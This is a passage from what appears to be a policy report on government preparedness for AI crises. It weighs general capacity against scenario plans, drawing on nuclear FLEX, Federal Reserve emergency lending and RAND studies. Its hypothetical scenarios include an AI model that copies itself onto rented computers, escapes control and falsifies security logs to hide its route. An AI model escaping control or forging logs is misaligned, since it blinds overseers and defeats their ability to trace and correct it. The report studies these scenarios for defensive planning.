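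The same people usually write the held-out scenarios and the others, so both sets may rest on the same mistaken beliefs. Having a separate team write the held-out scenarios helps somewhat. If the planner changes the package after a poor result and scores it again on the same eight scenarios, those scenarios have influenced the choice of package and no longer test how it handles unforeseen crises. With only eight scenarios, a single one also moves the result by 12.5 percentage points.

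### Acting before the cause is known

In the next test, the planner lists the steps for the first hours of a response and crosses out every one that depends on knowing what caused the crisis. A preparation passes if it is still useful for the steps that remain. In the case of the model on rented computers, waking the duty officer, comparing the copy with the original and saving the evidence all remain. The planner crosses out "notify the agency responsible for control incidents", because that step is only right if the model copied itself.

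Equipment failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 led to an accident that human errors made "much worse", according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum 2016) explains that the procedures of the time required workers to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis helped little if the prescribed equipment was broken or unavailable. After the accident, the industry moved towards procedures based on symptoms, which tell operators how to respond to what the plant is doing and protect its vital functions, whatever the cause.

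The nuclear industry went further after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a tsunami larger than the plant's designers had allowed for flooded its emergency power supplies and three reactor cores were damaged. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the American regulator then issued an order, dated 12 March 2012, that required plants to prepare for events beyond their design. The industry responded with FLEX, a stock of portable pumps, generators, batteries and hoses, with procedures for using them. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) explains that events beyond a plant's design are "essentially unlimited", so nobody can list them, but that the events most dangerous to a reactor have the same two consequences, a loss of power and a loss of access to the water that carries away the reactor's heat.

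Plants therefore plan for both consequences occurring at once at every reactor on the site, whatever the cause. They rely first on installed equipment, then on portable equipment kept on the site, and finally on equipment from elsewhere, until normal systems work again. After planning this general response, each plant checks which of five kinds of hazard apply to it (earthquakes, floods, storms, extreme cold and extreme heat) and decides how to store and move its FLEX equipment accordingly.

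Planners for AI crises could copy this order of work, but it depends partly on knowing which few functions keep a system safe. For a reactor, these are chiefly cooling the fuel and keeping the containment intact. Nobody has an equally short, agreed list for an advanced AI system. Lists do exist of the services an AI crisis might damage, such as hospitals, payments and electricity, and a government can prepare to keep those going without knowing what will threaten them.

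This test can mislead because different causes may produce the same symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early review of the procedures written after Three Mile Island, concluded that symptom-based guidelines could work in theory, but raised a concern about different accidents that share symptoms. An unexplained copy of a model might result from a theft, an escape or a contractor's forgotten test. Immediately disconnecting the machine running it is harmless if the copy came from a test, but warns a thief who holds other copies to hide them.

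A plan meant to work whatever the cause may also contain unnoticed assumptions about the cause. Under FLEX, planners assume that the reactors have shut down properly, that batteries still feed some equipment, that everyone on site can help and that there is "no active security threat". The last assumption is reasonable for an earthquake, but an AI crisis could well be caused by an attacker or by a model that acts like one.

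### Dependencies shared with the crisis

A crisis may make an otherwise useful preparation unavailable by disabling something it needs. To test for this, the planner lists everything the preparation relies on, such as electricity, a network, a supplier, a particular official or an accurate record, and checks whether each crisis would take any of these away. A hotline that runs on the government's own network would fail in an attack on that network, and it would be worse if the line kept working while the attacker listened in.

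Nuclear plant operators apply a similar rule to portable equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute asks them to split it between different places or keep it in a protected building, so that no single outside event can reasonably disable it all. The portable pumps also have a second connection point in case the main one is out of service.

A backup adds less safety than it seems to if it shares a dependency with the system it backs up. Suppose a crisis knocks out a hotline 5% of the time, so the government adds a second line that also fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both lines fail together in 0.25% of crises. If a shared network causes four of those five percentage points, both fail in about 4% of crises, sixteen times as often, so the second line costs as much as the first but adds very little protection.

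AI adds dependencies that older emergency plans did not have. A government might use a commercial model to sift reports during a crisis that the same model caused. The government's outside experts might all work for the company under investigation. The test catches only the dependencies that someone lists, and suppliers don't always know whose cables and data centres they rely on. The test can also lead planners to choose equipment so separate from daily work that nobody remembers how to use it.

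### Shelf life

The last of the five tests concerns how soon a preparation would stop working if nobody maintained it. The planner marks the details that will change, such as names, suppliers, model versions and numerical thresholds, and estimates how long each will stay correct. The planner can check a contact list directly by phoning ten people on it without notice.

Staff turnover quickly weakens a plan that needs several named people to act in turn. If a fifth of officials change jobs every year, 64% of the names on a list are still correct after two years (0.8²). If a plan needs four of those people, the chance that all four are still in post is about 17% (0.64⁴).

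Dynes and colleagues warned that an out-of-date plan can be worse than no plan, because officials wrongly believe they are ready. They and Quarantelli advise planners to concentrate on principles, since specific details go out of date and people ignore long documents. Even general preparations need updating. The FLEX guide first appeared in August 2012, and the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has since endorsed a fourth revision dated December 2016.

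This test favors vague plans. A plan to "work closely with relevant partners" will never go out of date, but it is useless. A plan that will soon go out of date may still be worth having if it does something nothing else can and somebody is responsible for keeping it current.

### Eight preparations through the five tests

An example makes the tests easier to compare. Suppose a planner uses four scenarios to choose preparations: the model on rented computers, a disease designed with a model's help, an AI-run attack on the power grid, and a senior official who uses lawful AI systems to seize power. The planner holds back a fifth, in which a faulty update makes a widely used model give subtly wrong answers. Hospitals, courts and banks have relied on those answers for weeks, though no one has attacked and no model has escaped.

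The scores below are illustrative judgements, not measurements. Breadth is the number of scenarios, out of four, in which a preparation would help at least partly.

| Preparation | Breadth (of 4) | Helps after the faulty update? | Works before the cause is known? | Free of shared dependencies? | Shelf life without upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact roster | 3 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Months |
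| Crisis line on the office network | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Years |
| Engineers with security clearance | 3 | Yes | Yes | Partly | One or two years |
| Power to cut off computing | 2 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Decades |
| Compute-threshold statute | 1 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Decades for the text, perhaps two years for the number |
| Public warning system | 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Years |
| Stolen-weights plan | 1 | Partly | No | Partly | Months |
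| Paper procedures for hospitals | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | About a year |

The power to cut off computing would help against the escaped model and perhaps against the grid attack. It would help only partly with the faulty update, because it would also switch off a service that hospitals use. It could be dangerous when an official is trying to seize power, because that official may be the person who controls the cutoff. So it is not a no-regret investment, even though it lasts for decades.

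A compute-threshold statute applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It works without a diagnosis of the crisis because developers' duties are already in force. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall below the threshold. Letting a regulator change the threshold would keep the statute useful for longer.

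The crisis line passes on breadth, would help after the faulty update, can be used without knowing the cause, and lasts for years. But it fails in the grid attack, when officials may need it most, because the attackers can reach the network it runs on. A total score would hide this failure, and the four good scores don't make up for it. Adding a second line on a separate network would be a cheap repair, so the failure is a reason to fix the crisis line rather than drop it.

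Something similar happens with habits that work well every day. Fire brigades aim to reach a fire fast and start work, which is right for a burning building. Quarantelli reports that some brigades turned minor chemical accidents into major ones by rushing in the same way, when they should have paused to identify the substance. Quick response suited one kind of emergency, but it had worked so often that it seemed a general rule.

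The paper procedures for hospitals, by contrast, are narrow. They only tell staff how to record patients and order medicines when the computers are down, and among the four scenarios used to choose preparations, they help only in the grid attack. A planner who looked at breadth alone would probably drop them. But they carry over well to the faulty update, because staff can go back to paper and their own judgement once someone notices the errors. They also don't rely on the systems whose failure makes them necessary. However, staff who never practise them will forget them.

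The stolen-weights plan is written for one particular scenario. (A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it.) The plan would start when someone confirms a theft, so it fails the test on causes. But its quick method of telling whether a copy matches the original and its list of whom to call at each large cloud provider don't depend on theft. The method could also show which users still run the faulty version after a bad update. Changing one sentence, so that the plan starts when an unexplained copy is running somewhere, would make it also cover the model that copied itself.

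### Surprises that no scenario contains

Tests of breadth and tests on held-out scenarios both rely on scenarios that someone imagined. This is true even though the preparations weren't designed for the held-out ones. A preparation could therefore do well in every scenario and still fail in a crisis that nobody foresaw. Mengesha and colleagues also ask raters to assume a generically competent government throughout. This keeps the ratings comparable, but the matrix doesn't measure how a capability performs when the government itself is failing.

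Dynes and colleagues recommended planning for likely disasters, arguing that people with vivid imaginations can always invent catastrophes so terrible that planning stops. This was reasonable because they had a record to draw on, in which American disasters had recently killed about 200 people a year. Planners for AI crises have no comparable record. Quarantelli himself later warned that the future would not repeat the past, and in 1994 he told planners to start preparing for new kinds of disaster in computing and biotechnology.

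Assumption-based planning offers another way to look for such surprises, because it starts from a plan and not from a list of threats. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND devised it for the American army, and Dewar (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, presented it as a tool for "very uncertain times". In Dewar's later book of the same title (2002), planners take a finished plan and go through five steps:

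1. They list the assumptions the plan rests on.
2. They pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan would fail without them, and vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly turn out false.
3. They choose signposts, which are early signs that one of these assumptions is failing.
4. They take shaping actions to help the assumption stay true.
5. They take hedging actions to prepare in case it fails anyway.

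This method can find a weakness in the response plan for the severe version of the rented-computers case, in which the escaped model had been writing the security logs. A planner working through the plan would come to the line "use the company's logs to establish how the model got out" and write down the assumption that the logs are true. That assumption is load-bearing, and it is vulnerable because software keeps the logs and can change them.

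A good signpost would be a mismatch between the logs and a record the model can't reach, such as the network provider's own count of the data sent out of the company's network. As a shaping action, the company could send its logs to a store where neither people nor the model can alter old entries. The hedge would be a way to trace copies without the company's logs.

The planner only had to ask what would happen if the logs were false, without imagining a model that forges them. The hedge would work just as well if a dishonest employee or a software fault had corrupted the logs. Plants prepare with FLEX in much the same way, by assuming that the power is gone without asking why. Planners can also use this method on general capacity. The assumptions behind a trained duty office might be that its staff can travel to work, that companies will tell them the truth and that ministers will listen.

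Assumption-based planning aims only to reduce avoidable surprises. According to RAND's page on *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders didn't anticipate or had "forgotten" they were making. The method helps planners find as many assumptions as possible, but not all of them. Every plan rests on countless assumptions, from working telephones to the loyalty of the police, so planners have to decide which ones are vulnerable by judging how likely each is to fail. Under deep uncertainty, experts may disagree about those judgements just as they disagree about scenarios, although it is easier to judge whether particular logs could be wrong than how likely an AI catastrophe is.

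A signpost that appears two days before an assumption fails is no use if the hedge takes a year to build, so planners have to compare the warning time with the build time. If the warning is too short, they must build the hedge now or accept the risk. Some failures come with no warning, and a hedge is the only protection against those.

The assumptions an organisation makes about itself are the hardest to find. Israel's assumptions about itself proved false in 1973. Few officials would readily list "we assume that this ministry is competent" among the things that might be wrong. An outside reviewer could do so more easily, though one from the same profession may share many of the officials' beliefs.

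## Dividing money and time between capacity and plans

A planner who knows which preparations are useful across scenarios still has to decide how much to spend on general capacity and how much on plans for particular scenarios. Nobody has the data to settle this, but a small calculation can show how likely an unforeseen crisis must be for general capacity to be the better purchase. The figures below are illustrative unless a source is named.

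### When plans beat capacity

Suppose a government has four equally likely scenarios on its list, and u is the chance that the next crisis is not on the list. Spending the whole budget on general capacity cuts losses by 30% in any crisis. A scenario plan cuts losses by 60% in its own crisis and by 10% in any other, since even the wrong plan contains some useful contacts. Having several wrong plans still cuts losses by only 10%.

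If the budget pays for all four plans, every listed crisis has one, and the average cut is 0.6 × (1 − u) + 0.1 × u, or 0.6 − 0.5u. This is more than 0.3 as long as u is below 0.6. If plans cost twice as much, the budget pays for only two, and half of the listed crises have no plan. The average cut falls to 0.35 − 0.25u, so plans do better only when u is below 0.2.

Both results depend on the chance that the next crisis is one with a plan. A plan that fits the crisis cuts losses by 0.5 more than a plan that doesn't, and capacity cuts them by 0.2 more than a plan that doesn't. So plans do better than capacity when the chance of having a plan that fits is above 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. A single plan covers at most a quarter of crises, so it does worse than capacity even when u is zero. A planner who cannot put a number on u can ask the easier question of whether the next crisis is more than 40% likely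 to be one that officials have planned for.

Good forecasts strengthen the case for plans. If the planner can afford two plans and knows that the scenarios they cover make up three quarters of the listed risk, plans are the better choice until u reaches about 0.47, instead of 0.2. Under deep uncertainty nobody can be sure of such a forecast, and the decision rules of Mengesha and colleagues leave probabilities out. If a crisis off the list does twice as much damage as a listed one, perhaps because nobody recognises it at first, the break-even point for four plans drops from 0.6 to about 0.43.

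### Plans that need people to carry them out

The calculation so far assumes that a plan works by itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, a RAND report by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) on another of RAND's crisis exercises, proposes both capabilities, such as better disease surveillance and monitoring of how AI technology spreads, and playbooks that use them. A government with no disease surveillance could not use a playbook that begins with a disease alert.

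Let k be the share of full capacity that a government has, from 0 to 1. Capacity now cuts losses by 0.3k in every crisis, and a plan that fits cuts them by a further 0.4k, so plans achieve nothing without capacity. Suppose half the budget buys two of the four plans and the other half buys k = 0.7, because the first few experts and legal powers are the most useful. The average cut is then 0.21 + 0.28 × (1 − u)/2, or 0.35 − 0.14u. This is better than spending the whole budget on capacity if u is below about 0.36.

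The mix does better than pure capacity because capacity has diminishing returns. If half the budget bought only k = 0.6, the mix would equal pure capacity at u = 0 and do worse at any higher u. If it bought k = 0.8, the mix would do better until u reached about 0.63. A planner should therefore find out how much the last hires add to an AI crisis team. If the tenth expert is nearly as useful as the first, diverting money to plans would gain little.

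The budget can also be split unevenly. Suppose three quarters goes to capacity, giving k = 0.87, and the rest buys a single plan. This mix beats pure capacity when u is below about 0.55, and it beats the even split when u is above about 0.04.

| How the government spends the budget (illustrative) | u = 0 | u = 0.2 | u = 0.4 | u = 0.6 | Beats pure capacity until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on capacity | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
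| Four plans that work by themselves | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | u = 0.6 |
| Two plans that work by themselves | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | u = 0.2 |
| Half on capacity, two plans that need it | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 | u ≈ 0.36 |
| Three quarters on capacity, one plan that needs it | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | u ≈ 0.55 |

The differences in the last two rows are small, and slightly different assumptions would change their order. The more robust result is that when plans depend on capacity, spending everything on plans is the worst choice, and the first plan is worth more than the second or third. The first is worth more because paying for it means giving up the least useful hires, while paying for later plans means giving up better ones.

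### Lead time and shelf life

The figures in the table apply only if every preparation is ready when the crisis comes. Suppose instead that general capacity takes three years to build and does nothing until it is finished. If the crisis is equally likely to come at any time in the next six years, capacity will be ready for only half of the possible dates, and its average cut falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If the crisis could come at any time in the next fifteen years, the average cut would be 0.24, and if it is certain to come within three years, the cut would be zero. A plan that takes six months to write would be ready for more than nine tenths of the dates in the six-year case, so plans have the advantage when a crisis is likely to come soon.

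The need to update plans, by contrast, favors capacity. If a plan goes out of date after eighteen months, officials have to write four versions to keep it current for six years. If every version costs as much as the first, a budget that would cover four unrevised plans covers only one. If each update costs a third of the original, the budget covers two plans, and the break-even point drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Capacity needs upkeep too, mainly salaries, so a fair comparison would count the cost of both kinds of preparation for every year they have to last.

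Technical advice in a plan can also become wrong quickly. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, describes a reversal among AI safety researchers. Two or three years ago, most thought developers should train models on alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people want) to help the models understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave this research out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A plan that told developers to include it would now recommend a step that many specialists think harmful.

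A planner can combine capacity and plans by working back from the date they will be needed. If a crisis is four years away and a law takes three years to pass, work on the law has to start within a year. A plan that takes six months to write can wait three and a half years, and will be more up to date if it does. But since nobody knows the date, a planner who follows this rule exactly could reach an early crisis with neither the law nor the plan. It is safer to start the slow items at once and write one short plan to cover the years before they are ready.

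Lead times can shrink after a shock. Watney points out that within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA and the defence research agency DARPA and passed the National Defense Education Act. Lawmakers also wrote most of today's biosecurity rules soon after the 2001 anthrax attacks. These cases weaken the claim that all slow work must start now. But a law passed soon after a disaster comes too late for that disaster, and Watney expects legislators to turn to panic measures, symbolic laws or rules written by industry if they have no well-vetted ideas ready. International agreements may be harder to speed up, since eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests.

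The scarce resource may be people rather than money. Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expects people with good judgement to be harder to find than funds. If the same dozen specialists would staff the crisis team and write the plans, the budget in the table is in effect a budget of their time. Each plan then takes time from the crisis team that its price doesn't reflect, although writing one also trains the people who would carry it out.

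### What preparations are worth if no crisis comes

Suppose a crisis would cause 100 units of loss and has a 10% chance of happening while the preparations last. Pure capacity would save 3 units on average, while four plans that work by themselves would save 5 if u is 0.2. Capacity is then the better choice if it also does more than 2 units of good in ordinary times. With a 50% chance of a crisis, it would need to do more than 10. Everyday usefulness can therefore determine the better choice when crises are unlikely, but it matters much less when they are likely.

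Watney's example is CAISI, America's AI security institute. He estimates that about $84 million a year would pay for it to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, and says there is "essentially no downside". This is nearly right about money, since CAISI would inform ordinary AI policy even if no emergency came, but less obviously right about people, because an engineer who joins CAISI is not available to an independent auditor or a company's security team.

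On its *Planning and Preparedness* page, RAND asks more generally which "no regret" investments could benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises. Jackson (2026) gives an economic answer in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper. He expects AI to cause frequent accidents, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. He treats a country's gain from AI as the benefit minus the cost of these accidents, so countries that keep this cost down could overtake those that developed advanced AI first.

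Jackson illustrates this with two countries, one of which gets advanced AI later but has accident costs 5% lower. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and that accidents cost the leader 97 a year and the follower 92.15. The leader then gains 3 a year and the follower 7.85. If the follower starts five years late, its total gains overtake the leader's about eight years after the leader began. But if accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, the leader gains 80 a year and the follower 81, and the follower doesn't catch up until 405 years after the leader began. The 5% advantage matters when accident costs are nearly as large as the benefits or exceed them. Jackson therefore treats resilience as a modest advantage in the mild futures he describes and as necessary for survival in the worst one.

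His measures range from household precautions to national policy:

- People would keep a bank account that their AI agent can't reach.
- Firms would limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour and how much of their systems it can change.
- Infrastructure operators would keep a way to run without AI.
- Data centres would be able to stop one customer's system without shutting down everyone else's.

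Jackson notes that in most cases these measures work before anyone knows the cause of the problem. Many also have other uses. Better biosecurity, for example, helps against natural disease.

Even Jackson's case for general resilience includes some measures that are close to scenario plans. He asks local emergency managers to find out whether they are allowed to cut power to a building that houses a disruptive AI agent, and warns that unless they and local AI firms have prepared, working out what to shut down could take too long to help. The everyday benefits of resilience are also spread unevenly. A firm may not protect itself if it expects trouble to arrive through a less careful supplier, so public money probably achieves more where firms underinvest than where they would have paid anyway.

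Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios in the paper, though he does not want governments to ignore them. He suggests that middling accidents might be steps towards extreme ones and an early chance to build things that help with both. Some measures would not carry over, such as an hourly limit on orders, which stops a faulty purchasing agent but does little against a system that finds another way to act. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in another RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its long-term options open. Their strategy includes ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons, a fairly specific threat, so a strategy for every future still has to pick some dangers to prepare for.

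### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a sweeping case for general capacity in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering in better shape, is usually a better route to safety than anticipation, which means predicting harm and preventing it. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopaedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains that anticipation is hard because planners must know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience needs "generalizable resources" such as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth and communication, which people can use on problems they did not foresee.

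Wildavsky's contrast differs slightly from the one between capacity and plans. He might call a scenario plan resilience, because it usually aims to cope with a crisis rather than prevent it. But such a plan needs much of the advance knowledge that he thought planners seldom have. His generalizable resources are close to general capacity.

Wildavsky's rule depends on whether people can predict a change and whether they know what to do about it, as Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book. Anticipation is the better strategy only when both are true. When only one is true, Wildavsky still leans towards resilience, because prevention may do harm and uses up resources that would have made people safer in other ways. By this rule, a government would plan in detail for a seasonal outbreak of a familiar disease but would prepare for an escaped AI model almost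 entirely by building general capacity.

Unspent money can be used in any crisis, so it would be the best preparation if carry-over were all that mattered. But money cannot buy experience quickly. A reserve fund would not have supplied in a week the Japanese linguists that American intelligence lacked before Pearl Harbor. Wildavsky lists wealth alongside knowledge and organisation, but a planner should treat them separately because they have very different lead times.

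The argument for resilience depends on people learning from their losses, so it fails for losses they don't survive. Short objects that industrial damage to the natural world may be nearing a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and the same objection applies to an AI system that nobody can bring back under control. Katzman's review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and a generic capacity to respond for unfamiliar ones. Advanced AI is both unfamiliar and possibly catastrophic, and Katzman gives no separate advice for that combination. Ten years before *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when a small error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

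The budget calculation averages over crises, so it doesn't show this problem. Suppose a response must cut losses by at least 0.45 to prevent permanent harm. Spending the whole budget on capacity cuts them by 0.3 in every crisis, which is never enough. The even split cuts them by 0.49 when one of its plans fits, so it prevents permanent harm only in those crises. A planner who can afford only one or two plans should therefore give priority to scenarios that could cause permanent harm, even if other scenarios are more likely.

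That exception could use up the whole budget. Wildavsky and Weiner note that only a limited number of evils appear, out of an unlimited number that might, and they warn of "err[ing] by exhaustion", spending resources until they run out on evils that never happen. In a guide to resilience, IRGC (2018) finds that analysts tend to give rare but very damaging events either too much emphasis or too few resources. Severity alone is therefore not enough reason to write a plan. Someone should also be able to name an action that would change the outcome, and to explain why officials couldn't improvise it in time.

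Short also argues that trial and error makes everyone safer only if the firms that make the errors report them and pay for them. Short thinks the evidence seldom supports assuming that companies, governments or unions will do this. The people harmed by an experiment are often not those who profit from it. A policy of learning from AI accidents therefore depends on reporting rules and independent investigators, which a government has to set up before the accidents happen.

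### Dafoe's argument for building assets

Allan Dafoe, who then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, reached a similar conclusion about research funding through different reasoning. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) describes impact in two stages. Research creates assets, and the assets later help somebody make an important decision well. These assets include written answers, competent advisers, the advisers' credibility and connections, a shared understanding of the risks and a field of trained people. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product.

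His main example is the international control of AI. He predicts that any blueprint written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", since too much depends on who holds power, which technical controls work and how governments see the danger. But he thinks trying to write one is still useful, because it prepares people to write the real plan when it is needed.

Dafoe's evidence is the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations depended on details no one could have foreseen, including Soviet espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which Dafoe considers the most serious plan, needed the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Groves,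 who had run the bomb project, nearly blocked the plan, and Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for it badly. The experts produced a good plan quickly but had too little influence over Baruch, who presented it.

Dafoe's argument is strongest for problems like this one, in which several governments bargain over years, and weaker for the first hours of a response. The right person to call at a cloud provider doesn't depend on Security Council politics, and a page of instructions written last month may well still be right. The 80% figure is also an estimate by someone whose job was to build the field, and it concerns research, not emergency plans.

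Still, it suggests a change to the budget calculation. If the people who write a plan are the ones who would respond, writing it also builds capacity that would help in other crises. Suppose a plan that works by itself cuts losses by 0.2 outside its own crisis instead of 0.1. With money for two plans, plans then beat capacity until u passes 0.5 instead of 0.2. A government that pays a consultancy to write the same document still gets 0.1. Dafoe adds that those who fund research to build a field may still do best to insist on good written work. The same probably holds for planning, since people who know that nobody will use their plan have little reason to think hard about it.

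### Leaving the planning to AI

If AI systems will soon write plans in minutes, a planner might do better to spend nothing on plans now and put everything into what AI cannot speed up, such as laws, trust between governments and experienced staff. In support of this premise, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR (a group that measures what AI systems can do), told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do more and more of their safety work. According to a summary by her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, she wants society to have a plan for using AI labour on the problems AI creates. She also wants early-warning systems and transparency rules for AI companies, which are most useful if they are in place before the crunch period.

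The saving can be large. If there is an even chance that AI systems will later do a hundred times as much planning as people can do today, a plan written now is worth about half as much as it would otherwise be, because half the time it makes no difference. A plan that fits then adds 0.2k instead of 0.4k, so the even split averages at most 0.28 and does worse than pure capacity whatever u is. By this reckoning, a government should stop writing plans and hire staff instead.

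But the calculation assumes that AI can replace everything a plan contributes. If Dafoe's 80% applies to emergency planning, AI replaces only the written fifth, and the value of planning today falls by a tenth instead of a half. The even split then beats pure capacity until u is about 0.29, compared with 0.36 before. The result depends on how much of a plan consists of words. During a crisis, an AI system can draft an order to a foreign data centre, but it cannot replace consent that the country needed to give earlier. According to RAND's planning page, a common finding across its work is that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it. This applies more clearly to tools and to agreements between institutions than to drafts.

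Cotra also acknowledges that checking everything an AI system produces slows the work down, while checking less gives the system the power to take over. Both problems are worse in a crisis than in a laboratory, because there is less time for checking and the system writing the plan may share the fault that caused the emergency. Companies would also have to divert their AI systems from commercial work when competition is fiercest.

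An AI system may be able to write twenty plans in an hour, but officials will need reviewers who can tell which ones are sound, and reviewers take years to train. Fast drafting is therefore a reason to hire reviewers early and have them practise on plans that people write now.

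## Legal authority and a named decision-maker

Officials may be able to draft an order to shut down a data centre quickly, but it is binding only if one of them already has the legal power to sign it. Legislators have to write that power into law beforehand, when they cannot yet describe the emergencies it will cover.

### The parts of an emergency power

For the model on rented computers, a law would have to answer five questions:

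- Who decides? One named official can act faster than a committee, but needs a deputy who takes over when the official is asleep, abroad or personally involved in the crisis.
- What may that official demand, order and spend? The list might include the cloud provider's customer records, an order to cut off the machines, and compensation for other customers who lose service.
- What triggers the power?
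- When does it lapse?
- Who checks it? A court, a legislature or an inspector can do so, as long as the decision-maker cannot dismiss them.

The trigger can describe an effect instead of a cause, as the symptom-based nuclear procedures do. For example, it could be "an AI system is running where nobody responsible for it can control it, and serious harm could follow within days". This wording is vaguer than "theft of a model's weights", so an official could apply it too broadly. Drafters who can't list the crises in advance can instead limit what officials may do, for how long and with whose approval.

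Approval takes time, though. Suppose a government can reach each of three officials within an hour 90% of the time. If all three must sign, the order goes out in that hour about 73% of the time (0.9³). If any one of them may sign, it goes out 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 1% chance of misusing the power in a given year, the one-signature rule makes the yearly chance of misuse about 3%, while the three-signature rule makes it almost zero unless they conspire. A law could let any one official sign and have the order lapse after 24 hours unless the other two confirm it, which would limit one official's misuse to a day. This compromise suits actions that officials can reverse, such as disconnecting a machine, but not deleting evidence or cutting a hospital's power.

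### The Federal Reserve's emergency loans

America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, has had a broad emergency lending power since 1932. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let its Board lend to almost any firm in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and did not list what might cause them. At least five members had to vote for the loan, and the borrower had to offer satisfactory security and be unable to get credit elsewhere. The Fed made a few small loans under this power in the 1930s and then none for about seventy years.

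In 2008 it used the section to help JPMorgan Chase take over the investment bank Bear Stearns, to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and to support markets in short-term company debt. The section's drafters could not have foreseen AIG's derivatives in 1932. Congress could hardly have acted as fast. The House voted down the government's $700 billion rescue plan thirteen days after the AIG loan and passed a revised version four days later.

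Even this broad power had disputed limits. The Fed did not save Lehman Brothers, and its officials later said that Lehman lacked the collateral for a legal loan. The economist Laurence Ball has argued that Lehman had enough.

The rescues of particular firms were unpopular, and in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 Congress restricted the Fed's emergency lending power. Under section 13(3), the Fed may now lend only through programmes open to many borrowers, and not to rescue a single failing company. It needs the Treasury secretary's prior approval and must report to Congress within seven days. But Congress kept "unusual and exigent circumstances" as the condition for lending. So the Fed could open a series of new lending programmes within weeks when a pandemic froze credit markets in March 2020, although Congress had not written the law with a disease in mind.

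Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the response in 2008, argued in 2019 that this narrowing had taken away tools that a future crisis would require. Drafters of an emergency power for AI crises might avoid having it narrowed in the same way by including reporting requirements and limits on favouritism from the start.

The comparison only partly fits AI. The Fed already had expert staff and could create the money it lent, and its borrowers wanted its help. An official who shuts down a data centre is coercing people, which makes abuse of the power more dangerous.

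### Radical optionality, premise by premise

Some lawyers would leave such powers out and build everything around them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call for governments to avoid over-regulating AI now while they prepare to regulate it well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Their argument starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
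2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A transformative technology with both civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should focus on measures that help whenever and however transformative AI arrives, and that barely burden companies. The "radical" part is that they want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping options open.

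The first, third and fourth assumptions support starting now because lead times are long. The argument rests only on a possibility, so it still works if oversight is likely rather than inevitable. In a July restatement, Bullock (2026) extends the period to "say, 15 years or so", which makes the need only slightly less urgent.

The advice to avoid strict rules for now doesn't follow from the four assumptions. Someone could accept all four and still want a licensing system tomorrow, because uncertainty about a danger can also justify caution. Winter and Bullock add three claims to support the advice. Governments have predicted technology badly, as when Congress regulated home taping in 1992, just before personal computers made the law mostly obsolete. Rules are hard to undo once people have adapted to them. New technologies have usually, though not always, done more good than harm in the long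 run.

The claim about undoing rules is the most open to challenge. Congress can repeal a law, though with difficulty, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so in such cases waiting to make rules also closes off options. Winter and Bullock reply that restricting research in democracies might not lower the risk, since authoritarian states would continue, and that advanced AI could prevent other catastrophes. These are judgements about an uncertain future, so they persuade only people who already share them.

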